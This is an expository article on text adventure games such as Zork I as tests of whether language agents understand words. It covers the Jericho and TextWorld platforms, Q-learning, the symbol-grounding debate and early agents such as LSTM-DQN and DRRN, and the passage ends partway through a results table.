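# Text-based games as tests of whether language agents understand words well enough to act on them

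## How text games work and how agents play them

A text game, or work of interactive fiction, is a computer program that simulates a small world, describes it only in words, and changes it when the player types a command. The genre became popular in the early 1980s, and AI researchers have used such games to test artificial agents since the mid-2010s. The games appeal to researchers because an agent perceives and acts in them entirely through language. An agent that knows what the words mean should therefore play better than one that does not, and should cope better with a game it has never seen. Whether good play is evidence of understanding depends on what the program prints, how the agent picks its next command, and how much the researchers' software helps it.

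### A few turns of Zork I

The standard example is Zork I, from the software company Infocom. Microsoft released the game's source code under an open licence in November 2025. The original Zork ran on a mainframe and was too large for early home computers (Microsoft, 2025), so Infocom split it into three games. All three ran on the Z-Machine, a virtual computer that let the same game file work on any make of hardware.

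In a sample session of Zork, the University of Illinois' *zork transcript*, the player starts in a field beside a white house, gets in through a kitchen window and walks west into the living room. The program prints a paragraph, called an *observation*, that describes a door nailed shut, a trophy case, a large oriental rug, a sword and a brass lantern. The player types a *command*, "move rug", and the next observation describes a closed trap door where the rug had been. The transcript stops there, but *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes the log of an artificial player that went further. It opened the trap door, took the sword and the lantern, and went down. The door crashed shut overhead and the screen read, "It is pitch black. You are likely to be eaten by a grue." (A grue is a monster that lurks in the dark.) The command "turn on lantern"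 then produced a description of a damp cellar.

The *parser* is the part of the program that turns typed text into an event in the game world. Zork I's parser recognises 697 words, including some synonyms, so "take lamp" picks up the lantern. It returns an error message for anything outside its vocabulary and grammar. The *inventory* is what the player is carrying, and it has a limit. The *score* rises at certain events. In the log, the player earned 10 points for climbing into the kitchen and 25 for entering the cellar, but none for moving the rug, opening the trap door or taking the lantern. The total of 35 out of a possible 350 gives a normalised score (points divided by the maximum) of 10 per cent.

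### The game as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step with incomplete information. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) defines the process by seven items, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ).

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Zork I |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states: everything true of the simulated world at one moment | Whether the rug has moved, whether the trap door is open, where every object is |
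| A | The actions: the words that make up commands | "move", "rug" |
| T | The transitions: the probability that a command turns one state into another | "move rug" uncovers the trap door; a thief turns up at random |
| Ω | The observations: all texts the player might see | The living-room paragraph |
| O | The probability of each observation, given the state and the last command | After "move rug", a sentence about the trap door and not a word about the cellar below |
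| R | The reward for a command in a state | 25 for going down, 0 for moving the rug |
| γ | The discount, between 0 and 1: a reward *k* turns away counts only γ^*k* times its face value | With γ = 0.9, 25 points two turns away are worth 20.25 now |

The agent's goal is to maximize the expected discounted sum of its rewards. It sees only observations, never the state itself, which is what "partially observable" means. For example, the description of the field in the opening scene of Zork I mentions a small mailbox. The mailbox starts closed with a leaflet inside. After the player opens it and takes the leaflet, it is open and empty, but the command "look" produces the same description as before. The player's inventory differs between the two states only while the player holds the leaflet. If the player leaves the leaflet in another room and returns to the field, both the description and the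 inventory are the same as at the start, even though the state is different.

Other gaps in a game's text interfere more with a player's plans. Côté and colleagues point out that a game may reply "taken" whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, and that a player facing a locked blue chest needs to remember which it was. Games also shorten their descriptions of rooms the player has already visited. In an older version of Zork, recorded in PR-IF's *Transcript*, a player who returns to the living room is shown its name and told about the trophy case, but the rug isn't mentioned until the player types "look". Experimenters often reduce this problem. Hausknecht and colleagues gave their trained agents the output of "look" and "inventory" on every turn, and *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) ran its games in a "verbose" mode that always prints the full room description.

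### How trial and error puts a value on a command

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns by trial, adjusting its choices so as to raise its reward. Many of the agents in this field do so by estimating a number, Q(o, a), for each pair of an observation *o* and a command *a*. The method comes from Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, who define the Q-value as the discounted reward to expect from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. (They write it for states. Agents in text games have to make do with observations.) After each turn the agent has a reward *r* and a new observation *o′*, and it shifts its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just found:

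new Q(o, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(o, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q available at o′]

The learning factor α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every estimate starts at zero. The agent happens to go down the trap door and earns 25 points. Its estimate for "down" becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (25 + 0.9 × 0) = 12.5, while the estimates for the commands that led there stay at zero. On the next playthrough, opening the trap door earns no reward but leads to an observation where the best command now has an estimate of 12.5, so the estimate for "open trap door" rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 12.5), or about 5.6. The playthrough after that raises "move rug" to about 2.5, because each playthrough passes credit for the 25 points back by one more command.

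After long training the estimates settle. In the log that Hausknecht and colleagues printed, the agent valued "push rug" at 23.47, "open cover" at 26.00, "take all" (which picks up the sword and lantern) at 28.88 and "down" at 31.94. Each value is about nine-tenths of the next, as a discount of about 0.9 would produce. The value for "down" also fits, since its 25 points plus 0.9 times 7.35, the agent's value for its best command in the dark, comes to 31.6. The agent chooses commands at random, with odds that favour higher values, which keeps it exploring. Before the rug was moved, it valued "take all" at 23.46, so it was almost equally likely to choose that or "push rug".

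In the log, with the trap door open and the lantern still on the trophy case, the agent valued "down" at 24.94, which is the 25 points and almost nothing after them. With the lantern and sword in hand, it valued the same command at 31.94. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives*, use this cellar as their example of a bottleneck, because a player who arrives without the lantern can neither go on nor go back for it, and the game gives no reward for fetching it. The agent's values had come to reflect that, but we can't tell from the update rule whether it learned something about lanterns, because nothing in the rule refers to meaning. The rule would work just as well if each observation were a row number in a table. Watkins and Dayan's proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes a look-up table, along with endless repetition of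 every action in every state.

Agents in text games replace the table with a neural network, since no table could hold every text a game might print. The network turns the observation and the command into lists of numbers and computes Q from those, and training reduces the gap between the two sides of the update. The wording can make a difference here because, as Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) note in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, such a network generally gives similar texts similar representations and so similar values, which a table would not do.

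### Games written by people and games made to order

Most of this research runs on two platforms. Jericho, introduced by Hausknecht and colleagues, lets agents play games written for people to enjoy, such as *Zork I*, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and the horror story *Anchorhead*. It passes the agent's command to the game and returns the observation and the score. It can also save and restore a position, fix the random events so that runs repeat exactly, and read the game's internal tree of objects, which records, for example, whether the lantern is in the living room or in the player's hands. Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas (2022), in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, count 57 games in Jericho and rate them the hardest environments in the field because their designers meant to trick and hamper players. Jericho is still in regular use. *EMemBench*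 (2026) uses it to test long-term memory, and *TALES* (2025), a suite of text games whose maintainers keep adding new models, includes results for Claude Fable 5 on Jericho games.

TextWorld, a platform by Côté and colleagues, generates new games. A researcher sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the richness of the language, and the software builds a world to match. It represents the state of the game as a list of facts (the apple is in the fridge, the fridge is closed), and each possible action as a rule that removes some facts and adds others. The generator can work backwards from the ending. To make a quest that ends with eating an apple, it puts the apple in the player's hands, creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and shuts the fridge. The game begins in that last state. Grammar rules then turn the facts into English.

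TextWorld keeps a game's world separate from its wording, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. The same game can be presented as a furnished modern house or in a bare vocabulary with object names like "stand42". Côté and colleagues suggested training agents on games whose objects keep their functions but change their names, so that the agent has to learn what an object is for by interacting with it. Jericho does not offer this control, and its worlds and prose were not written for experiments. The tradeoff is that TextWorld's games are simpler. Their quests are single chains of actions, and they have no other characters.

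### The valid-action list

Zork I accepts commands of up to five words from a vocabulary of 697, which Ammanabrolu and Riedl calculate gives 697⁵, or about 164 trillion, possible commands on every turn. Nearly all of them are gibberish. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that of 240 billion four-word strings from a 700-word vocabulary, the parser would accept perhaps 100 million, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. An agent that starts by typing at random would practically never type "move rug", let alone often enough to learn that it is useful.

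Jericho narrows the choice of commands in two steps. First, it extracts the game's command templates, such as "put … in …", from the game file. This leaves about 115 million possible commands in Zork I, which has 237 templates with two blanks to fill. Jericho can then produce a *valid-action list* of the commands that would change the game's state right now. It saves the position, fills every template with the names of the objects at hand, and tries each resulting command, restoring the position after each attempt. It keeps the commands that change the object tree, but can miss a few because some games record certain changes outside the tree. In the living room with the rug still in place, the list had nine entries, including "throw leaflet at lantern" and "take antiquity", the latter apparently meaning the sword "of great antiquity".

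An agent can get through nine commands by trial and error. The list also reduces how much the agent needs to understand, because it includes only commands that change the game's state. Hausknecht and colleagues remark that an agent without common sense has "no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it", but eating the chest changes nothing, so it never appears on the list. The list also reveals hidden facts. Yao and colleagues observe that an offer to unlock a box reveals that there is a locked box. In Zork I, the description is the same whether the mailbox is open or closed, but the list includes "close mailbox" in the first case and "open mailbox" in the second. Hausknecht and colleagues call the list a handicap, meaning an allowance to the weaker player, as in golf, and ask researchers to report whether they used it. TextWorld has its own version, which also includes commands that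 only return information. Côté and colleagues say that using it makes the game multiple choice, so the agent no longer has to type its own commands.

### Starting without language, and starting with a great deal

An RL agent trained from scratch does not know what a rug is at first. It learns the word only from the text and points of the game it is playing, and this takes a lot of practice. The agent in the log practised for 1.6 million turns and was then scored on the same game. A large language model (LLM) agent gets its commands from a model pretrained on vast amounts of text, so it has already learned that rugs cover things and lanterns give light before it plays Zork I. That text may well include Zork I itself, whose transcripts and source code are on the public web. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) reports that RL methods usually need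 hundreds of thousands of interactions on Jericho. An LLM agent might need fewer because of what it already knows. The two kinds of agent also tend to play under different rules. *Learning to Play Like Humans* notes, when comparing them, that the RL agents pick from commands the game engine supplies. A gap between their scores can therefore come from prior knowledge, practice or the list of commands, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

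### Two questions about meaning

Researchers have used text games to study whether knowing what words mean helps an agent act, and whether acting teaches an agent what words mean. Yao and colleagues study the first question in RL agents. Their example is a player on a cliff who considers typing "jump". Anyone who understands both words can foresee the result, but an agent that treats them as mere labels has to jump at least once to find out. On the second question, Ammanabrolu and Riedl hypothesise that acting does teach meaning, and that interaction and grounding (the tie between a word and something outside the text) are key to building agents that use language well. The spells in Infocom's *Enchanter* games illustrate this question better than the cliff does. The player has to cast spells such as "frotz" and "rezrov", which are in no English dictionary, and learns what they do by playing.

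Whether word meanings help an agent play and whether playing teaches it those meanings are separate questions, and the answers can differ. A language model might play well from what it has already read and learn no new words from the game, while an RL agent might learn everything it knows by acting but learn only which texts go with which points. The two questions also need different experiments. Researchers can test whether meaning helps by keeping the game world fixed and removing the meaning from the words. To test whether acting teaches meaning, they can let an agent act and then test its grasp of the words outside the game where it learned them.

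## Why understanding words was expected to show in action

Before Zork existed, researchers were testing a program's grasp of English by what it did in a simulated world. The best-known early example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It took typed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" and carried them out in a virtual world of blocks, cones and balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe its hand-written rules in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Parsing rules found the structure of a sentence, inference rules worked out unstated facts (such as where a block is after a move), and action rules changed the world. One axiom held that two blocks cannot be in the same place, which ruled out any reading of a sentence that would put them there.

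Winograd's code made "red" pick out red blocks in SHRDLU, just as the code of Zork I makes "take lamp" move the lantern. An agent playing a text game sees the words but not the code, so it must either know beforehand what the words do or find out by playing. The idea that this tests understanding draws on several older arguments about meaning, some of which count against using text games this way as well as for it.

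### Meaning as use

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. We judge whether the assistant understands the word by what they bring. Wittgenstein called such exchanges language-games. *Interactive language learning* (Petrache, Rebedea and Trăușan-Matu, 2020) describes text games as a dialogue between player and program and calls them a modern interpretation of his theory. It also argues for having agents interact with a world, not just read about one, because people rarely state what everyone can see, which leaves much of what we know about physical things unwritten.

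In the slogan "meaning is use", "use" can also mean just which other words a word appears with. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", and language models learn about words from the words around them. If use were only this, reading would be enough and games would add nothing. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reject this reading of the slogan. For them, use means what people do with language to convey their intentions to other people. A text game captures only part of that. Commands in Zork I have effects, but the player is mostly not trying to work out what somebody else wants.

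### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read its output. A classical computer program handles symbols purely by their shape. Harnad compares it to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words that need defining. This is very difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Codebreakers manage similar feats with ancient scripts, but only because they can draw on a language they already know and a life's experience. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

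His proposed solution is to connect the most basic words to the senses. The learner first forms *iconic representations*, analogue copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. From these the learner extracts *categorical representations*, the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Other words can then be learned from descriptions that use the basic ones. A learner who has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the senses can recognise a zebra after being told that it is a striped horse.

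Even on Harnad's strict view, a learner can get most words from text, provided that it has first grounded a small set of them by recognising and handling the things they name. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) used graph theory to look for the kernel of a dictionary, a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions alone. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad puts the smallest such set at around 1,000 words.

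According to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, as summarized by Jansen (2021) in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, people probably give concepts their meaning at least partly through mental simulations built from perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this family of theories with the word "football", which on such a view is tied to representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of the ball. Barsalou also objected that theories in which the mind works on abstract symbols have to explain how perceptual experience turns into those symbols. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this the transduction problem.

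Simulation gives the clearest link between meaning and action. If understanding "turn on lantern" involves imagining a dark room getting lighter, a player who understands the command has some idea of its result before typing it. The player on the cliff in the example from Yao and colleagues would likewise have some idea of what a command will do.

### The octopus

By 2020, language models trained only to predict text were doing well on comprehension tests, but Bender and Koller argued that such training could not produce understanding. They defined *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and *meaning* as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to evoke. To them, understanding meant recovering the intent from the expression. They reasoned that because intents are about something outside language, a learner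 that sees only expressions has no way to work out which intents go with them.

Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what to suggest because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. GPT-2, a language model of the time, produced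 the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message.

That part of the argument now looks weak. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The claim about meaning can survive this, because an octopus that gives excellent advice about coconuts would still be unable to pick one out from a row of objects. But this defence gives up the difference in behaviour that a test needs to distinguish a system that understands from one that doesn't.

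In *A Game Interface to Study Semantic Grounding in Text-Based Models*, Mickus, Constant and Paperno (2021) looked for words that cannot be told apart from context alone. Players of their online game saw sentences with a word blanked out and chose between two candidates. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, but only two of six attempts at "hyena" versus "jackal" succeeded. These early figures come from people who already knew the words, so they show how much a reader who understands the context can infer from it. A text game would help distinguish "hyena" from "jackal" only if its programmer had made the two animals behave differently.

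### Trying things out

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, make the most direct case that a learner has to act. They sort a language learner's possible experience into five "world scopes": small curated collections of text, the internet, perception, embodied action, and social life. One of their test questions is whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They argue that a system that had watched endless video would probably fail, because it had never thrown things to see how they fly and can't test a new hypothesis by intervening. Another is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text may reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, but handling them shows that they have a similar weight and texture, while oranges and bananas both have peels and can be eaten.

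Text games fit awkwardly into this scheme. Bisk and colleagues don't count a learner as perceiving if it can succeed without perception, which rules out any agent that plays by text. They don't count it as embodied if someone could enumerate its actions and their consequences, and Jericho does roughly this when it compiles its valid-action list. But they also say that researchers can study questions from a higher scope without a learner that belongs there, and they name TextWorld as one place to study how an agent works out which words refer to the same thing. Their position therefore supports using text games to isolate one part of language learning, but it doesn't imply that a text-game agent has the experience they think language requires.

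### The argument in steps

The case for text games takes something from each of these authors. It can run as follows.

1. Knowing what a word means includes knowing what follows from acting on the thing it names. Someone who knows the word "lantern" expects light after "turn on lantern".
2. A text world responds to commands with consequences, and these depend on the state of the simulated world as well as on the command.
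3. Words mean much the same in a new situation as they did in an old one.
4. So an agent that knows what the words mean can foresee consequences in situations it was not trained on, and should choose better there than an agent that treats words as labels.

The word "includes" in the first premise allows people who think that meaning also requires perception or intention to accept it. The third premise often goes unstated, and it has exceptions. Ammanabrolu and Riedl describe commonsense knowledge as a set of prior expectations about how an environment behaves, and they ask what an agent should do when an expectation fails, as when a vampire turns out to love garlic. The conclusion holds only if other things are equal. A player can understand every word of Zork I and still forget the lantern, get lost or never think of moving the rug, and an agent with a poor memory will play badly however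 much English it knows.

The different kinds of experiment bear on different steps.

| Kind of evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Asking a model what a command will do | Premise 1: whether its grasp of words includes consequences |
| Letting an agent act, then testing its grasp of the words elsewhere | Premise 2: whether a text world's consequences can teach meaning |
| Renaming the things in a world | Premise 3: how far good play depends on words keeping their usual meaning |
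| Removing the meaning from the words | The comparison in step 4: whether meaningful words give an agent an advantage over labels |
| Play in worlds the agent has not seen | The prediction in step 4: whether the agent chooses well outside its training |
| Scores of agents trained and scored on one game | None of the steps directly, since the agent has practised the situations |
| Scores of large language models | The prediction in step 4, if the solution was not in the training data |

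### Does a text world contain anything except words?

Harnad's dictionary suggests an objection to text-based games, which is that they connect words only to other words. When an agent types "turn on lantern", the game sends back a paragraph about a damp cellar. An agent that doesn't know what "damp" means can learn it only from other paragraphs, because it never sees the lantern or feels the damp. Harnad held to this view in *Vector Grounding?*, where he wrote that a language model would have "a shot at" grounding if it were also an autonomous robot that could recognise and handle things in the world, but not as long as it dealt only in words.

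One reply builds on a concession by Bender and Koller. They imagine a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but never shown what any program does. It could not be expected to run a program, because they define a Java program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the training data left out. But they accept that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. A learner equipped to recognise those would have "partial grounding" and could conceivably learn what Java means. A text game provides something similar on each turn, since the agent sees a command paired with its result. Bender and Koller also allow that people can talk about abstract worlds, such as a computer's file system. The world of Zork I is at least as definite as a file system. Its object tree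 exists even when the program isn't describing it, and the command "take lamp" changes that tree in a way that looking up a word doesn't change a dictionary.

A text game ties words to something that isn't text. An agent's words are *functionally grounded* when its use of them correctly predicts and controls what happens in its environment. Carta and colleagues aimed for this in 2023 when they trained a language model by trial and error. By this standard, an agent has grounded "rug" in Zork I if it expects "move rug" to reveal something and uses the command when it wants to get below the house. It doesn't need to know what a rug looks like. But the standard is relative to the environment. If a programmer made lanterns spread darkness, an agent that expected darkness would be functionally grounded in that game and wrong about real lanterns. How much a text game can teach about a word's real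 meaning therefore depends on how faithfully the game's author modelled what the word refers to. Zork I models a lantern as little more than an object that can be carried and lit.

Jansen, who surveyed 108 articles on text worlds and related environments, argues that the lack of visual perception is a benefit. In a 3D simulator, an agent has to identify the objects in an image before it can decide what to do with them, and it usually has only a few actions to choose from. A text world removes the need for this visual step and typically offers dozens of verbs, so researchers can study higher-level reasoning about objects and actions. Because actions have definite results, researchers can also check an unexpected solution by running it. Perception can be added later, as in the hybrid worlds Jansen describes, such as ALFWorld, which presents the same household in both text and 3D. An agent that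 first learned the tasks in text later completed them faster in 3D than one trained on both together.

This is a good reason to use text worlds, but it only postpones Harnad's question. It also assumes that knowing what to do with a thing can be cleanly separated from knowing how it looks and feels. On Barsalou's account it may not be, because the concept itself is partly perceptual.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that perception is what matters. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A word can be tied to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed they are talking about, to a store of facts, or to a thing in the world. They argue that only the last, *referential grounding*, solves Harnad's problem, because the other four connect one representation to another. To show that this is true even of sensory representations, they imagine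 a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It could continue any recording convincingly, but it would have learned by predicting the next clip, as a language model learns by predicting the next word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Searle's similar view, from 1980, that adding cameras and microphones to a computer supplies "just more Chinese". If that is right, the objection to text worlds also applies to richer simulators and to robots.

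The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that two conditions together produce reference. An internal state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and a history of selection, such as training, must have given it the function of carrying that information. The connection can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words go back through other people to someone who has. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text connects a language model to the world in the same way. For selection, they point to the further training that rewards models for accurate answers, since accuracy depends on how the world is. In a blog post on the published paper, they suggest more tentatively that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position of the pieces because this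 helps it predict.

The same reasoning seems to apply to text games. Suppose training on Zork I strengthens an internal state of an agent because that state indicates whether the lantern is lit, which matters for scoring points. By these two conditions, the state is about the lantern in the game. This doesn't make it about lanterns in general, and a network trained from scratch has no other connection to them. An LLM agent might have both kinds of reference, to lanterns in general from its pretraining text and to the game's lantern from further training on the game.

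Harnad was not persuaded by the 2023 version and replied that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. A blind person can learn about colour from what others say, but only because that person has grounded enough other words in direct experience. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that counts but considers the problem unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system could have internal states about the world without understanding language, and they do not claim to have shown that language models understand anything.

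The objection limits what a text game can test, because playing well cannot show that an agent would recognize a lantern if it saw one. But the first premise of the argument concerns only whether the agent knows what happens when it acts on a lantern. A text game can test that without settling whether the agent's words refer to anything outside the game.

### Can an agent play well without meaning?

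The opposite objection is that an agent might choose all the right commands and still understand none of them. In the classic example, Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in answer to those that come in. His replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what any of them mean.

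An RL agent can learn its Q-values in a look-up table that identifies each text only by a row number. Yao and colleagues found that agents could reach high scores even when each text was replaced by a random code. Language models have also used shortcuts to score well on tests of reading comprehension. Bender and Koller recount how BERT, an earlier language model, did unreasonably well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that telltale words no longer pointed to one answer, its score dropped to chance. BERT did significantly worse than chance on another dataset, which was designed to stop models from relying on overlap in wording between two sentences.

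The usual answer is to test the agent on something new, because a table has no row for a text that has never come up. Bender and Koller make this argument about the octopus, which would have to memorise an unlimited number of replies because people always have new things to say. Step 4 of the argument is therefore about situations outside the agent's training. But a situation can be new without testing understanding. An agent that has learned to pick up whatever a recipe lists will do well in a kitchen full of unfamiliar food, because copying a name from the recipe into a command requires no knowledge of food.

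Passing a test is stronger evidence of understanding when an agent would be unlikely to pass without it. Suppose an agent that understands the words would pass a test nine times in ten, and one that only matches patterns in the text would pass six times in ten. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent understands by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the pattern-matcher would pass only one time in ten, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. Experimenters can therefore improve a test by finding and removing shortcuts that let a pattern-matcher pass. This doesn't help with Searle's Chinese Room, which is stipulated to pass every test without understanding, so the ratio of the two pass rates is always one. Someone convinced by Searle's argument will not accept a score on a text game, or on any other test, as evidence of understanding.

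Ammanabrolu and Riedl favour text games as a place to learn language, but they accept that an agent could solve every puzzle in a game and still leave us unsure what it understood. They suggest also asking a system to create new games. If it wrote a quest in which a restaurant serves cookies before anyone has gathered the ingredients, that would reveal a gap in its knowledge of cooking that a high score might have hidden.

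## What the scores of agents trained from scratch showed

From 2015 to 2020, researchers judged text-game agents mainly by their scores. Most of these agents were neural networks that started with random settings and learned everything from play, including how to interpret each word. They scored high in small worlds built for research and low in games written for people. In both, it was hard to tell how much of the score came from understanding the text.

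### Learning to read from points alone

*Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) introduced one of the first such agents, LSTM-DQN. The first of its two parts read the game's text. It gave each word a vector (a list of 20 numbers), initially random. It then passed these vectors one at a time through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose output at each word also depends on the words before it, and averaged the outputs into a single vector for the whole text.

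The second part turned that vector into a Q-value for every verb and every object in the game. A command was one verb plus one object, and its value was the average of their Q-values. If "eat" had a value of 0.8 and "apple" 0.6, "eat apple" had 0.7. When a command turned out better or worse than predicted, training adjusted both parts of the agent, including the word vectors, so the agent learned about the word "apple" only through how it related to points.

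Narasimhan and colleagues tested the agent in two worlds. They wrote the first, Home World, to make reading hard and planning easy. It has four rooms, four quests and a vocabulary of 84 words. The quests are worded awkwardly on purpose. For example, "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" means the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple. The second, Fantasy World, came from the developers of Evennia, a toolkit for building online text games. It has 1,340 words, 222 possible commands and up to 100 descriptions of a single room. The player's quest was to cross a broken bridge, with a 5 per cent chance of falling off.

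To see whether processing the text with an LSTM made a difference, they also trained agents on two simpler kinds of input. A *bag of words* records how often each word appears but not the word order. A *bag of bigrams* does the same for pairs of neighbouring words.

| Input | Home World quests completed | Fantasy World quests completed | Fantasy World average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | About 10% | 5% | Poor |
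| Bag of words | 46% | 82% | −12.68 |
| Bag of bigrams | 48% | 97% | −26.68 |
| LSTM | 100% | 96% | −11.33 |

The two simpler agents failed in Home World because they could not tell apart quests like the one above and its mirror image, "Not you are hungry now but you are sleepy now". The two sentences contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so their word counts and pair counts are identical. In Fantasy World, which had text not designed to defeat word counts, the bigram agent completed as many quests as the LSTM, though it took a worse route and lost more points.

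The Home World result shows that the LSTM used word order, which is part of reading, but it does not show that the agent worked out what "not" and "but" do. Home World has 12 quest sentences and at most three descriptions for each of its four rooms, which makes at most 144 different texts. The agent needed about 50 rounds of training to reach 100 per cent, each with 50 playthroughs of up to 20 turns, so it had up to about 50,000 turns to learn the right command for each text separately.

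Narasimhan and colleagues also plotted the word vectors after training, with similar vectors close together. The words formed four groups, one for each room together with its objects and quest words. For example, "pizza" and "kitchen" were near "hungry". Since the vectors had started out random, this pattern came entirely from play. The words in each group matter for the same quest in Home World, even when they refer to things as different as hunger and a kitchen. The agent had learned which words are relevant to which reward, a simple case of functional grounding.

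Finally, they built a second Home World with the same rooms on a different map, and gave a new agent the reading part of the agent trained on the first map. The new agent reached the best possible play almost 20 rounds sooner than one trained from scratch, so what the first agent had learned about the text was useful beyond one map. But the rooms were the same, so the new agent would have benefited even if the first had learned only to tell them apart.

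### Matching a command to a situation

LSTM-DQN needed a separate output for every verb and object, which limited it to short commands from a fixed set. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, removed this limit with the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN). They worked on games that offer the player a few choices on each turn, often whole sentences. DRRN scores each choice with

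Q(o, a) = g(f_o(o), f_a(a))

Here f_o is a network that turns the observation into a vector, f_a is another that does the same for the command, and g combines the two vectors into one number. He and colleagues mostly used the inner product for g, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The agent repeats this for each command on offer, so the list can be any length.

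In *Machine of Death*, one of their two games, the people around the player suddenly look up in terror and flee the street. The player can "Look up" or "Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward". DRRN's vectors had up to 100 numbers, but suppose they had only two, and that training had produced (4, 1) for the observation, (4, 0.6) for "Look up" and (−5, −1.5) for the other command. Then

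Q(o, "Look up") = 4 × 4 + 1 × 0.6 = 16.6

Q(o, "Ignore the alarm …") = 4 × (−5) + 1 × (−1.5) = −21.5

These vectors are made up, but the trained network produced the two Q-values. The agent picks an action at random, with odds of e to the power of the difference between the Q-values. Here that is e^38.1, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to one in favour of looking up. Before training, both values were close to zero, so the odds were about even.

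Ji He and colleagues scored the endings of each game by hand. In *Machine of Death*, for example, the player loses 20 points for being shot by the image of Jon Bon Jovi. DRRN averaged 11.2 in that game, compared with 5.2 for the best network that did not encode observations and commands separately. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had experience. In the other game, *Saving John*, whose best ending was worth 20, DRRN averaged 18.7.

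They also tried to check whether DRRN had learned meanings or just memorised text. Two people reworded almost all the commands in *Machine of Death*, and the network had never seen about 19 per cent of the words in the new versions. Its average score fell only from 11.2 to 10.5, which He and colleagues took as evidence that it was extracting meaning.

This rules out one kind of memory, in which the agent recognises a command only when every word is the same, but it is weaker evidence of anything more. "Look up" became "Turn up and look", which keeps both original words, and their order made no difference because DRRN's input was a bag of words. The observations were not reworded, so the agent could still recognise each situation exactly and had at most nine commands to tell apart. The weaker networks also kept their scores after the rewording, going from 3.4 to 3.6 and from 5.2 to 5.1, so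 an agent could evidently cope with the paraphrases and still play badly.

### Full-sized games

DRRN became a standard agent for text games, and *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a prominent technique. Hausknecht and colleagues adapted it to Jericho's games, which expect typed commands, by having it choose from the list of valid actions. They also replaced the bags of words with networks that read words in order. They then compared DRRN with three other players on 32 games.

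| Player | Source of its commands | Practice on each game | Average normalised score | Zork I, out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 stock commands, such as "north" and "take all" | None | 1.8% | 0 |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules, helped by a language model | None | 4.9% | 10.3 |
| TDQN, an extension of LSTM-DQN | Templates filled with words from the game's vocabulary | 1 million turns | 6.1% | 9.9 |
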